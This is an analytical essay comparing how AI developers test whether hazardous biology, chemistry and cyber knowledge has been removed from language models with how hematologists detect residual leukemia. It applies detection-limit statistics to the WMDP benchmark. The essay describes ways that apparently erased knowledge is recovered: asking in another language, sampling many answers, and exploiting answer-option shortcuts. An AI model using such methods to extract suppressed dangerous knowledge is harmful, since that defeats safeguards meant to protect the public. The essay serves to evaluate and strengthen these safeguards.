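# Declaring dangerous knowledge removed from AI models when tests have limited sensitivity

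## What it means to say that knowledge has been removed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, some of which bears on biological weapons, chemical weapons or computer attacks. Developers who do not want a released model to help with such things have several ways to remove the knowledge or keep the model from learning it. They then test the model. If the test finds nothing, someone has to decide whether to claim only that the model failed a certain set of questions or that the knowledge is gone. Researchers disagree about what more is needed to justify the second claim. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, distrust even the studies that report recovering supposedly removed knowledge, because some of those tests add new information to the model.

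Doctors who treat blood cancers face much the same decision. After chemotherapy, a patient's bone marrow may still contain cancer cells, but too few to detect under a microscope. Hematologists therefore state how few cells a test can find, use more than one kind of test, and test again later. No published work seems to apply this practice to removing knowledge from language models, so the comparison here draws on two separate literatures.

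### Knowledge in the weights, and three ways to get it out

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for using them. Given some text, the procedure yields a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training shows the model text and adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. What people call the model's knowledge is a set of tendencies in these predictions, not pages of text stored in a file. In a harmless example from *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), Meta's model Llama2-7b gave "magic" a probability of 22% after the words "Harry Potter studies".

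The same weights serve many subjects at once. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as distributed and entangled across the parameters, with no identifiable unit that holds a given fact. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) points out that the weights that make a model a competent biology tutor also encode the hazardous part of biology, so a change aimed at the hazardous part also affects the model's tutoring.

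Unlearning starts from a finished model and changes its weights. The developer needs a forget set, which is text representing what the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text representing what it should keep. Most methods then train the model a little further on an objective with two terms. One term lowers performance on the forget set or scrambles the model's internal activity on it, and the other penalizes damage on the retain set. Unlearning is appealing because it takes little computation. Eldan and Russinovich needed about one hour on one graphics processor to treat a model that had taken more than 184,000 such hours to train.

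Data filtering acts earlier, by leaving dangerous documents out of the training data. There is more text than people can read, so developers find these documents with keyword lists and automatic classifiers that need little compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous documents. Only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

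Knowledge localization includes the dangerous material in training but tries to control where in the model the knowledge is stored. Shilov and colleagues reserved certain components of the network (neurons and attention heads) for the subject they wanted to remove. Training examples labeled with that subject could change only the reserved components, which the researchers set to zero after training. Labeling errors do less harm this way because unlabeled examples of the subject also updated mostly the reserved components. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a separate removable module for each dangerous subject, so one training run with four subjects gives 16 possible versions of the model. They tested this on models of up to 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use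 knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used the method in any production model.

Developers can also combine these routes. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes adding removable parts to an already trained model, steering the hazardous knowledge into them, and cutting them out. A light round of unlearning is then used to remove any hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.

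### Removal, suppression and refusal

When asked who Harry Potter's two best friends are, an ordinary model answers Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. There are at least three ways to stop it from giving that answer.

The simplest approach is refusal. Developers train the model to decline dangerous questions, or they add a filter that blocks those questions before they reach the model. Either way, as Anthropic says of its own safeguards, the knowledge in the model does not change, and a user who gets around the safeguard gets the answer.

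Eldan and Russinovich wanted more than that. For each token in the Harry Potter books, they estimated what a model not trained on them would have predicted, partly by replacing distinctive names with generic ones ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"). They then trained Llama2-7b toward those predictions. The method worked well on their own tests. In the model's output, Harry's best friends became "a talking cat and a dragon". The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell to zero when rounded to four decimal places, and a familiarity score based on 300 prompts dropped from 0.290 to 0.007. They wrote that they had effectively erased the model's ability to recall the content. They also reported a few leaks, such as the model still listing Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They warned that their tests might miss cleverer ways of extracting the material, and released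 the model so that others could try.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that when researchers asked a model treated to forget Harry Potter who he is, in Russian, it correctly described a fictional character from the novels of J. K. Rowling. The same question in English had produced "a British actor, writer, and director". The fact was still in the weights, and the treatment had mainly changed how the model responded to English prompts. Knowledge is suppressed, rather than removed, when the model stops showing it but someone can still recover it from the weights. Residual knowledge is whatever target knowledge remains after an attempt at removal. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the term for a quantity that auditors can estimate from a model's internal representations, and finds that attacks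 succeed more often on models with more of it.

What would count as removal, then? Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field uses the word "unlearning" far too loosely, and they want to reserve it for one strict meaning. Take the full training data, delete the forget set, and train again from scratch. The result is the exact-retraining reference, a model that never saw the material. Because training involves chance, a second run would give a slightly different model, so the reference is really a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution. It is approximate if

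Dist(unlearned, retrained) ≤ τ

where Dist is some chosen measure of distance, in the weights or in behavior, and τ is a tolerance fixed in advance. Shankar and colleagues, who reviewed the main families of methods up to mid-2026, found none that gets as far as equivalence with a retrained model.

If the forget set is just the Potter books, the reference model in the strict definition would still have been trained on newspapers and encyclopedias that mention Hogwarts. It would probably give the Russian answer too, so the English answer about a British actor is the one that looks wrong. Yoon and colleagues make the general point that lower scores on the forgotten material are not always better, since a retrained model may still get some of it right.

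The definition is also hard to apply to weapons knowledge, because nobody can list every document from which a model learned a dangerous skill. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a capability may come from unknown records, and that a convenient forget set can leave some of them out. Even if a developer matched the reference model, that model might still be able to help with a weapon because it had learned how from documents nobody thought to delete. Safety researchers therefore tend to ask instead whether the knowledge is usable or recoverable. That question is reasonable, but it has no built-in standard of success, so the field had to find one elsewhere.

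### WMDP and the 25% mark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test meant to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security without publishing any. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A public list of dangerous questions would itself be a hazard, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to the hazardous knowledge, closely related to it, or one component of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop. The test has 4,157 questions in one version of the paper and 3,668 in the conference version.

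Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The researchers count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed to help build a weapon, but one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since building a weapon also takes reasoning. They defined the goal of unlearning as lower accuracy on WMDP with little loss on general tests such as MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects. Their method lowered the score of the model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, while its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. They described the new WMDP scores as near random.

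This practice caught on because the test is public and automatic, takes little compute to run, and comes with documents to use as a forget set. Its makers also trained a probe, a classifier applied to the model's internal activity, and it did only slightly better than chance. They held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on those was similar to accuracy on the public ones both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the proxy tracks dangerous knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still measures forgetting by accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions, with WMDP's documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

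But a model that knows nothing would score 25%, and so would a model that cannot get its answer out. When Li and colleagues tried to force answers from a larger model after unlearning, it produced gibberish. A model that had never been trained on virology would presumably give fluent but wrong answers. For that reason, Yoon and colleagues class this family of methods as obfuscation and hold that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. In cybersecurity, the test also had little range to measure what Zephyr-7B knew or lost, because the model started only 18 points above guessing.

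The general score, the other half of the standard, can also hide losses. Overall MMLU accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on the virology and computer security sections fell sharply, so the method had also removed introductory material that the researchers wanted to keep. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) makes it a condition of a valid claim that the evaluation has enough resolution to distinguish broad preservation from preservation at the boundary of the target.

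### Remission, and what the microscope misses

In acute myeloid leukemia, a cancer in which immature white cells crowd out normal blood production, about 80% of patients reach complete remission after the first round of chemotherapy. Teixeira, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *Current and Emerging Techniques for Diagnosis and MRD Detection in AML*, report a 99.9% reduction in disease. These patients may have no symptoms or signs of leukemia. Without further treatment almost all of them relapse, and even with it more than half relapse or develop drug-resistant disease. The relapses come from leukemic cells that the conventional examination did not find.

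Hematologists call those cells MRD, which now stands for measurable residual disease. It used to stand for minimal residual disease, and many doctors still use the older term. Jamroziak and Puła (2024), for example, open *Measurable Residual Disease in Hematological Cancers* with "minimal". Teixeira and colleagues date the change to 2018 and connect it with newer, more sensitive tests. The change was a good one, because "minimal" suggests that somebody knows how little disease is left. "Measurable" refers to what a test can detect, and a patient without measurable disease may still have some.

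A negative result is likewise defined by the sensitivity of the test. For multiple myeloma, a cancer of the marrow's antibody-producing plasma cells, the international myeloma working group requires a test that finds no cancerous plasma cells among at least 100,000 marrow cells. Tartaglione, Tagliaferro and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple Myeloma Measurable Residual Disease*, add that a negative sequencing result should always be reported with the sensitivity reached in that sample. These results can affect whether a drug is approved, since the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted MRD negativity as an early endpoint for the accelerated approval of myeloma drugs.

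Flow cytometry identifies rare cancer cells by the proteins on their surface. A technician adds antibodies that stick to particular surface proteins, each antibody tagged with a dye of its own color, and a machine reads the colors cell by cell, covering millions of cells in a short time. Cancer cells have abnormal combinations of these markers. The standard myeloma protocol uses eight colors in each of two tubes. In the second tube, it also stains proteins inside the cell to check whether the suspicious cells all descend from a single ancestor. It can detect 20 abnormal cells among 10 million and gives a result in three to four hours, without needing a sample from before treatment. However, it requires fresh cells, and it can produce false negatives because the markers can change with treatment or as the disease progresses.

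Sequencing detects cancer cells by a signature in their DNA. Antibody-producing cells and their precursors rearrange their antibody genes as they mature, and all the descendants of one cancerous cell share its rearrangement. The laboratory reads that sequence from a sample taken at diagnosis, when cancer cells are plentiful, then searches later samples for it and counts how often it appears relative to the number of cells analyzed. The test can't be done without the early sample. Finding one cell in a million takes DNA from about three million cells, and a thin or diluted sample makes the test less sensitive even though the report may look the same. In acute myeloid leukemia, laboratories instead track a mutation, if the patient has a suitable one. Jamroziak and Puła describe a small study of 19 patients in which molecular monitoring of certain mutations detected relapse while flow cytometry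 still showed complete remission.

The comparison with language models is imperfect. A laboratory can count the cells it examined, but there is no agreed unit for knowledge of virology. Leukemia can also grow back on its own, whereas a model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them. Still, in both fields, whoever signs the claim needs to know how much could have been there without the test finding it, which second test would catch what the first one misses, and how long a negative result remains valid once the patient has gone home or the weights are on other people's computers.

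## Theory: what a negative result can show

A laboratory that reports finding no leukemia has compared a reading with a threshold. Clinical laboratories have a standard way to set that threshold, which requires little more than a mean and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely repeated readings scatter). The same calculation works for a multiple-choice test of a language model. On the WMDP benchmark, it places some scores that researchers called near random above the level of guessing.

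### Blank, detection and quantification

Setting the threshold starts with samples that contain none of the target. These do not always read zero. A healthy marrow can contain a few cells whose surface markers resemble those of leukemia, and a marrow recovering from chemotherapy can contain more. The limit of blank (LoB) is the highest reading to expect from such a sample:

LoB = mean(blanks) + 1.645 × SD(blanks)

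*Standard Operating Procedure to Optimize Resazurin-Based Viability Assays* explains that the factor 1.645 comes from the normal, bell-shaped distribution, in which 95% of readings lie below the mean plus 1.645 SDs. One blank in 20 will therefore exceed the limit by chance and cause a false alarm.

The limit of detection (LoD) also needs "low positives", samples with only a little of the target:

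LoD = LoB + 1.645 × SD(low positives)

If a patient's true level is exactly the LoD, 95% of repeated readings will exceed the LoB, so the test will miss this patient one time in 20. It will miss patients with lower levels more often.

A test can detect something without measuring it well. The limit of quantification (LoQ) is the lowest level at which repeated measurements agree closely enough. Laboratories set the required agreement by convention and express it as a maximum coefficient of variation (CV), the SD divided by the mean. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* accepts a CV of up to 20%. For leukemia, Tettero, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Aspects of Flow Cytometry-based Measurable Residual Disease Quantification*, propose a CV below 30%.

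When a test counts cells, its precision can be estimated from the count. Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, in which the SD is the square root of the mean. A count of 50 cells therefore has an SD of about 7 and a CV of 14%, while a CV of 10% requires 100 cells. Tettero and colleagues suggest that a cluster of 20 abnormal cells can be enough to recognize leukemia, and 50 enough to measure it. Among 500,000 cells, those counts correspond to an LoD of 0.004% and an LoQ of 0.01%. Examining a million cells halves both figures. The standard myeloma protocol examines 10 million, so the same counts correspond to 2 and 5 cells per million.

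Tettero and colleagues call such figures a best case because they leave out background noise and other laboratory problems. The figures are slightly optimistic even if random variation in the count is the only source of error. If a myeloma patient has 2 cancer cells per million, a sample of 10 million cells contains 20 of them on average, but it contains 20 or more only about 53% of the time. For a 95% chance of reaching 20, the true level has to be about 2.8 per million. A limit of detection based on counting to 20 is therefore a different quantity from one calculated with the formula, although both are called the limit of detection.

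### Samples with nothing in them

No test can find a cancer cell that is not in the sample. If a patient has one cancer cell per million and the laboratory examines N million cells, the chance that the sample contains none is e^(−N), which is 37% for one million cells and 5% for three million. This is why sequencing requires three million cells, and better chemistry would not change that requirement.

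Turned around, the same reasoning gives an upper bound on what a clean result could have missed. If each of n independent trials has probability p of a hit, the chance of no hits at all is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No hits in 100 trials leaves a 95% upper bound of about 3%, and no hits in 1,000 leaves about 0.3%.

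The myeloma criterion is a clean result among 100,000 marrow cells. Under the rule, that result gives an upper bound of 3 cancer cells in 100,000, and a patient with exactly one in 100,000 would pass 37% of the time. To detect disease at one in 100,000 by flow cytometry, the laboratory has to examine 2 to 5 million cells, according to LLS's *Facts About Measurable Residual Disease (MRD)* (2025), a fact sheet from an American blood cancer charity. At that level of disease, samples of this size contain 20 to 50 cancer cells on average, which matches the counts that Tettero and colleagues use.

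The rule also applies to blank samples. Jum'ah, Otteson and colleagues (2025), in *Measurable Residual Disease Analysis by Flow Cytometry*, validated a leukemia test at the Mayo Clinic. They tested 25 normal marrows, found no abnormal cells in any of them, and set the limit of blank at zero. They then mixed marrow from three leukemia patients into normal marrow in known proportions, and the test detected the leukemia in all three at 0.01%. But with only 25 normal marrows tested, the exact formula still allows for false alarms in up to 11% of normal marrows.

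### What a guesser scores on WMDP

The benchmark's public implementation, Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, uses the version with 3,668 questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of one model, lists 1,273 questions for biology and 408 for chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for computer security.

The simplest blank is a model that guesses every answer at random. Its score averages 25%, with an SD of √(0.25 × 0.75 / n) for n questions. *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science* (2025) uses the same binomial formula to calculate that a guesser would get about 71 of 283 four-option questions right, with an SD of 7.3. On the 1,273 biology questions the SD is 1.2 percentage points, so the limit of blank is 27.0%.

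A low positive here is a model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Only the guessed questions add scatter, so the SD is √((1 − k) × 0.1875 / n). Putting this SD into the formula for the limit of detection and solving for k gives about 5% for biology, which corresponds to an expected score of 28.9%. The chemistry section is less sensitive because it has only 408 questions.

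| WMDP section | Questions | Limit of blank | Limit of detection | Answers known at that limit | Limit of quantification (CV 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 27.0% | 28.9% | 5.3% (67 questions) | 30.8% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 28.5% | 31.9% | 9.2% (37 questions) | 35.0% |
| Computer security | 1,987 | 26.6% | 28.2% | 4.2% (84 questions) | 29.7% |

A model that could answer 67 of the biology questions without guessing would score above the limit of blank 95% of the time. A model that could answer 25 would score below it about two-thirds of the time, and its developer could then truthfully report a score no different from guessing.

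If the assumptions behind the table hold, three of the four scores that Li and colleagues called near random were positive results. Zephyr-7B's 24.9% in computer security is near random, but its 29.3% in biology is above the limit of detection. The larger model they treated, Yi-34B, fell from 76.3% to 30.9% in biology and from 45.8% to 29.2% in computer security, and both of the lower scores are also above the limit. These scores come from the earlier version of WMDP, which had more questions in total, so its limits were probably a little lower than those in the table.

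### Where the guessing model breaks down

These assumptions probably don't hold, and the most doubtful is that a model without the knowledge would score 25%. In the biology section, the longest option is correct in 42% of questions, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). A program that always picked the longest option would score above every limit in the table without knowing any biology. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct when they appear, and the small model in that study tended to choose them regardless of their position. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) identifies 405 of the 1,273 questions as answerable without seeing the question. So the extra four points in Zephyr's biology score may reflect leftover virology knowledge or exam technique that unlearning didn't affect.

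A preference for one letter causes a different error. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models only the answer options from 11,990 Ukrainian judicial exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, far above the limit of blank for a test that long. But it had answered A on 92% of the items, and A was correct in 28.9% of them. Ovcharov's remedy is to move the correct option into each of the four positions in turn and average the four scores. A model that ignores the content of the options then scores 25%, whichever letter it prefers.

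Removing the questions that one model can guess can leave many that a stronger model can guess. Ovcharov used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard every item that it could often answer without seeing the question. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the questions, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, a stronger model that played no part in the selection, scored 51.5% under the same conditions. This blank score therefore depends on the model as well as the test. A blank measured on a small model can be much too low for a stronger one, and much of the published work on unlearning uses small models.

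The formula also assumes that guesses are independent. Suppose the biology questions came in groups of five, each drawn from one research paper, and a model tended to get a whole group right or wrong together. The test would then have about 255 independent items instead of 1,273, and the limit of blank would rise from 27.0% to 29.5%. Zephyr's 29.3% would fall below that limit and be negative again. Repeating a question doesn't necessarily add independent trials. Ovcharov showed each item eight times with the options in random order, but some orders came up more than once, and a model on fixed settings gives the same answer to the same order.

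Hematologists would measure a blank rather than assume one. Tettero and colleagues ask for at least ten control marrows, preferably from people close to the patients' age, and for new controls whenever the method changes. The nearest equivalent for a language model is another model that never learned the material. *Deep Ignorance* reports four models trained with different filters for hazardous biology. On multiple-choice questions selected to resist shortcuts, they scored between 34.0% and 36.8%, while the same kind of model without filtering scored 43.0%. The four scores have a mean of 35.3% and an SD of 1.1 points, so if these models count as blanks, the limit of blank is about 37%.

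Four models are too few, and they may be low positives because filters let some documents through. The questions and models also differ from those of Li and colleagues, so the numbers aren't comparable point by point. But a filtered model that retains ordinary biology can apparently work out a fair number of answers. If its score is typical of a model without the dangerous knowledge, an unlearned model that scores 25% has fallen below that level, which fits Yoon and colleagues' view that lower scores are not always better.

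### How much a negative result should change someone's mind

Whether to believe a negative result depends partly on how likely residual knowledge was before the test. Suppose 900 of 1,000 treated models have residual knowledge at exactly the limit of detection. The test misses 5% of these, or 45 models, and correctly passes 95% of the 100 clean ones, or 95 models. Of the 140 models that pass, 45 (32%) still have the knowledge. If only 100 of the 1,000 had it before the test, the test would pass 5 of those and 855 clean ones, so only 0.6% of the passes would be wrong.

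In general,

odds after a negative result = odds before × miss rate ÷ share of clean models that pass

With the standard limits, the multiplier is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, so a negative result divides the odds by 19. This is strong evidence only about knowledge at or above the limit of detection. In the biology example, a model that retains 2% of the answers passes about 66% of the time. If 900 of the 1,000 models are like that, 594 of them pass, as do 95 clean models, so a negative result lowers the probability of residual knowledge only from 90% to 86%.

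The prior usually differs between methods. An unlearned model that once answered virology questions well has high prior odds of retaining some of that knowledge, while a model trained on filtered data has lower odds, depending on how much the filter missed. The same WMDP score is therefore better support for a claim of absence in the filtered model. People can reasonably disagree about the prior, and someone who distrusts unlearning will need more than one clean score to change their mind.

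In medicine, a test's ability to find cells is also distinct from its ability to predict relapse. Tartaglione and colleagues use "clinical sensitivity" only for the ability to predict relapse, which depends on where the disease is in the body and how it behaves, as well as on the laboratory. The limits above describe only the laboratory's contribution.

### Two tests are not always better than one

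If one test misses residual disease 20% of the time, and so does another, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss it only 4% of the time. The full formula is

chance that both miss = miss rate of A × chance that B misses a case that A has missed

The pair misses 4% only if B does as well on the cases A missed as on the others. If B misses half of the cases A missed, the pair misses 10%. If B misses all of them, the pair misses 20%, the same as A alone.

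In the clinic, different tests commonly miss cancer for the same reason. When blood dilutes a marrow sample, cancer cells are scarcer in every test run on that sample. Tettero and colleagues estimate that residual leukemia is about ten times rarer in blood than in marrow. Myeloma can be patchy, so a needle may draw from a healthy spot, and then flow cytometry and sequencing are both likely to come back negative. A blood test for the protein that the cancer secretes doesn't depend on where the needle went. Tartaglione and colleagues think combining marrow and blood tests may be the most accurate approach, though they note that no prospective study has yet validated it.

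Technicians can search flow cytometry data from leukemia patients in two ways. They can look for the marker pattern that the patient's leukemia cells had at diagnosis, or for any pattern that differs from normal marrow. If the cells lose their original pattern during treatment, the second method may still find them, but it is also more likely to give a false positive when the marrow is recovering. Tettero and colleagues recommend using both methods.

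Unlearned models can also fail two tests for a single reason. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) applied a common unlearning method called NPO to Zephyr-7B and tested it on WMDP biology with multiple-choice and free-form questions. The model scored 26% on multiple choice, however many answers they sampled, and its free-form answers showed no leakage. But the free-form answers were gibberish, and when the researchers added a fifth multiple-choice option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. They concluded that NPO had removed too much. Two negative results from a model that cannot produce a coherent answer are closer to one result than to two. A test that bypasses the model's output, such as an internal probe, could at least fail for different reasons.

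Combining tests, even independent ones, raises the false-alarm rate if a positive on any one of them counts. Two independent tests that each raise a false alarm on 5% of clean samples raise at least one on 9.75%, and five such tests on 23%. A laboratory can compensate by making each test stricter. To keep the overall rate for two tests at about 5%, each has to stay near 2.5%, which means replacing 1.645 with 1.96 in the formula for the limit of blank. On WMDP biology, this raises the limit of blank from 27.0% to 27.4%. The limit of detection rises with it, which cancels part of the sensitivity gained by adding the second test.

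### Asking the same question a thousand times

Most tests of unlearned models use greedy decoding, in which the model produces the most probable token at every step, so each question gets one fixed answer. Chatbots usually choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) draw n answers to one question, count how many leak the target information, and calculate an upper bound on the probability that the next answer will leak it.

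If S of the n answers leak, the paper's 95% upper bound on the leak rate is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S. When S is zero, this reduces to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which the rule of three approximates. After 1,024 clean answers, the sample size in several of the paper's experiments, the bound is 0.29%. Five leaks would raise it to about 1%. The paper also gives a bound for graded scores, where an answer can leak part of the information. This bound is looser because it makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. With 1,024 answers, it equals the observed share of leaking answers plus 3.8 percentage points.

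Scholten and colleagues tried the yes-or-no version on Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. Under greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked. With sampling, the bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. A high bound does not by itself prove a leak, since 28 clean answers would also leave a bound of about 10%, but here sampling did produce correct answers.

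The bound applies only to one exact wording of one question, as the researchers state. A thousand clean answers in English would have revealed nothing about the Russian question that the same model answered correctly. Even when the bound is small, a persistent user could still get a leak. If the true leak rate were 0.29%, someone who asked another 1,024 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one.

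Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore measure what happens when someone asks repeatedly. They score each answer from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full leak) and define

leak@k = expected value of the highest score among k answers

To estimate it, the researchers drew 200 answers per question. One of their tests was TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, so a model can know the answers only if it trained on them. A model trained on the whole set scored 0.29 with one answer and 0.89 with 128. After unlearning with NPO, it scored 0.21 with one answer and 0.75 with 128. The researchers conclude that almost all existing unlearning methods fail to achieve true forgetting.

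But the paper's table also includes the exact-retraining reference, which scored 0.17 with one answer and 0.62 with 128. That model had never seen the facts these scores suggest it leaked, but it can guess them with enough tries. In another of the paper's examples, a model trained without the relevant news article was asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and at least one of its 64 answers was correct (669).

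The limit of blank applies here too. A rule that counts any correct answer among 128 as a failure would fail most models that never knew the material, and it would fail more of them as the number of answers grew. The relevant measure is how far a model's score exceeds the reference, which is the score of a model that never learned the material. NPO exceeds it at every number of answers. The new method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose scores 0.04 with 128 answers, which they present as near-zero leakage. The reference is 0.62, so the method has overshot by the strict definition of unlearning, though a developer may well prefer that for weapons knowledge.

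### Cells have a unit and knowledge does not

All of the medical examples involve something that can be counted. A report of 2 in a million means two cancer cells per million marrow cells. Hematologists can agree on what one cell is, and another laboratory can repeat the count. The unit is still imperfect. Tettero and colleagues report that the number of leukemic stem cells adds information about a patient's risk, so some residual cells matter more than others.

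A language model's score depends on how the questions are asked. In *Deep Ignorance*, the model with the strictest filtering scored 35.4% on a multiple-choice test and 24.4% on a cloze (fill-in) test of the same subject. With a threshold of 25%, the same model would test positive on multiple choice and negative on cloze.

Tests that use free-form answers still depend on how those answers are scored. One author in TOFU is named Moshe Ben-David, and a model with no knowledge of him may call him Amos Golan in a sentence that otherwise matches the correct answer word for word. A score based on word overlap would be high for that answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore use a second model to check whether the answer implies the true fact, and they acknowledge that the value of leak@k depends on the scoring rule.

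Even a perfect score on a perfect test would be hard to interpret, because a percentage doesn't show which answers a model may still know. The limit of detection for WMDP biology is about 67 known answers. These may be useless if they are scattered across the subject, but if they all concern one technique, they may be most of what a person needs to know about it. This is less of a problem when counting leukemic cells, which are roughly equivalent wherever they came from.

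Other possible units include the probability of a leak per answer and the amount of further training needed to bring the knowledge back. Each could have its own blank and limit of detection. There is no agreed way to convert between them, so a developer who states a limit of detection also has to name the test, format and scoring rule behind it.

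## Calibration studies: checking the tests on known cases

To calculate a limit of detection, a laboratory needs some samples that it knows are free of cancer and others that it knows contain a little. Both are hard to get. Researchers have only begun to make such known cases for language models, and several common tests have already failed on them.

### Marrow with a known history

Nobody can inspect every cell in a person's marrow, so a laboratory has to infer from the person's history that a sample contains no leukemia. According to Tettero and colleagues, the usual sources of such samples are healthy donors, people who have marrow taken during surgery, and patients with a cancer that has not reached the marrow.

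These are poor blanks for a leukemia patient who has just had chemotherapy, because healthy cells resemble leukemia more often in recovering marrow. Laboratories therefore also need recovering marrow without leukemia, which they can often identify only by waiting to see whether the patient relapses. Suitable samples come from leukemia patients who finished treatment and never relapsed, or from people who had chemotherapy for a cancer elsewhere in the body. One marker combination turned up so often in recovering marrow that Tettero and colleagues advise against using it to track leukemia.

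A healthy donor may not be a perfect blank. Some older people carry a clone of mutated blood cells that is not leukemia, and a technician can mistake these cells for residual disease. The experts agreed to leave out controls that are obvious outliers, such as those more than two standard deviations from the mean. This guards against the occasional bad control, but it also lowers the limit of blank, so a patient with the same kind of harmless clone is more likely to get a false positive.

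Known positives are easier to obtain, because a laboratory can dilute leukemic marrow with normal marrow, as Jum'ah and colleagues did at the Mayo Clinic. The proportion of cancer cells is known, although the mixture may not reproduce the changes that treatment causes in the cancer cells' markers. Tettero and colleagues say a laboratory should ideally measure ten very weak positives three times each. The US Food and Drug Administration advises laboratories to show that they can measure disease at a tenth of the level at which doctors act. For acute myeloid leukemia, that level is usually 0.1% after two rounds of chemotherapy, so the test should work at 0.01%.

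### Four laboratories and one cutoff

Two laboratories that have each validated a test can still get different results for the same patient. The European LeukemiaNet, Tettero and colleagues' research network, checked for this by comparing two antibody mixtures that target the same eight proteins but use different dyes. Four laboratories ran both mixtures on 62 samples, some from diagnosis and some from follow-up. The percentages of leukemic cells that the two mixtures detected correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.98).

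That figure doesn't show that the low readings agree, and those are the ones that matter for residual disease. Leukemia can fill much of the marrow at diagnosis and almost none of it at follow-up. Across such a wide range, the correlation can be close to 1 even if the low readings disagree.

In a second exercise, one laboratory measured six follow-up samples with both mixtures, and four centers analyzed the 12 resulting data sets. With a cutoff of 0.1%, all four centers agreed on nine (four positive and five negative) and disagreed on three. The centers were analyzing the same recorded cells, and the differences came from gating, the step in which an analyst draws boundaries on a plot to decide which cells count as leukemic. The experts then reviewed the outlying results together and resolved them by moving the boundaries and, in one case, choosing another marker combination.

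A hospital that analyzes its own samples has no such meeting, so the rate of disagreement before the discussion probably reflects practice better. Twelve data sets from six samples are too few to estimate that rate well. Also, no one knew how much leukemia the six samples contained, so the four centers could have agreed on a wrong answer.

Scott, Devonshire and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations from the AML molecular MRD expert advisory board*, report that laboratories differ much more in their genetic tests for acute myeloid leukemia than in the test for chronic myeloid leukemia. Both tests use the same chemistry, but the test for the chronic disease has had years of standardization, including an international scale on which laboratories report their results.

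The board's priority is therefore reference material, batches of a sample with an agreed value that everyone can calibrate against. It wants these batches to consist of whole cells, so that laboratories have to extract the genetic material themselves and errors in that step show up too. The board would like the World Health Organization to approve the top standard, which manufacturers could use to calibrate their own. The laboratories it surveyed named lack of time and money as the main obstacles.

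### Deleted records that still looked familiar

The nearest thing to a certified blank for a language model is the exact-retraining reference, a model retrained without the data to be deleted. Pretraining is usually too expensive to repeat, but fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to new material, is not. If a company fine-tunes a model on its own records and someone later asks the company to delete 200 of them, an evaluator can repeat the fine-tuning without those 200. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, used such retrained models to evaluate a popular deletion test.

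The test is a form of membership inference, which uses a model's behavior to infer whether it trained on a given record. Gulati and Wunder measured how badly the fine-tuned model predicted each record (its loss) and divided that by the original model's loss on the same record. A low ratio means that fine-tuning improved the model's predictions of that record. They compared the ratios for the deleted records with those for records that had not been in the fine-tuning data. The result is an AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen deleted record has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen comparison record. An AUC of 0.5 means that the test separates the two groups no better than chance, which evaluators commonly take as a sign of forgetting.

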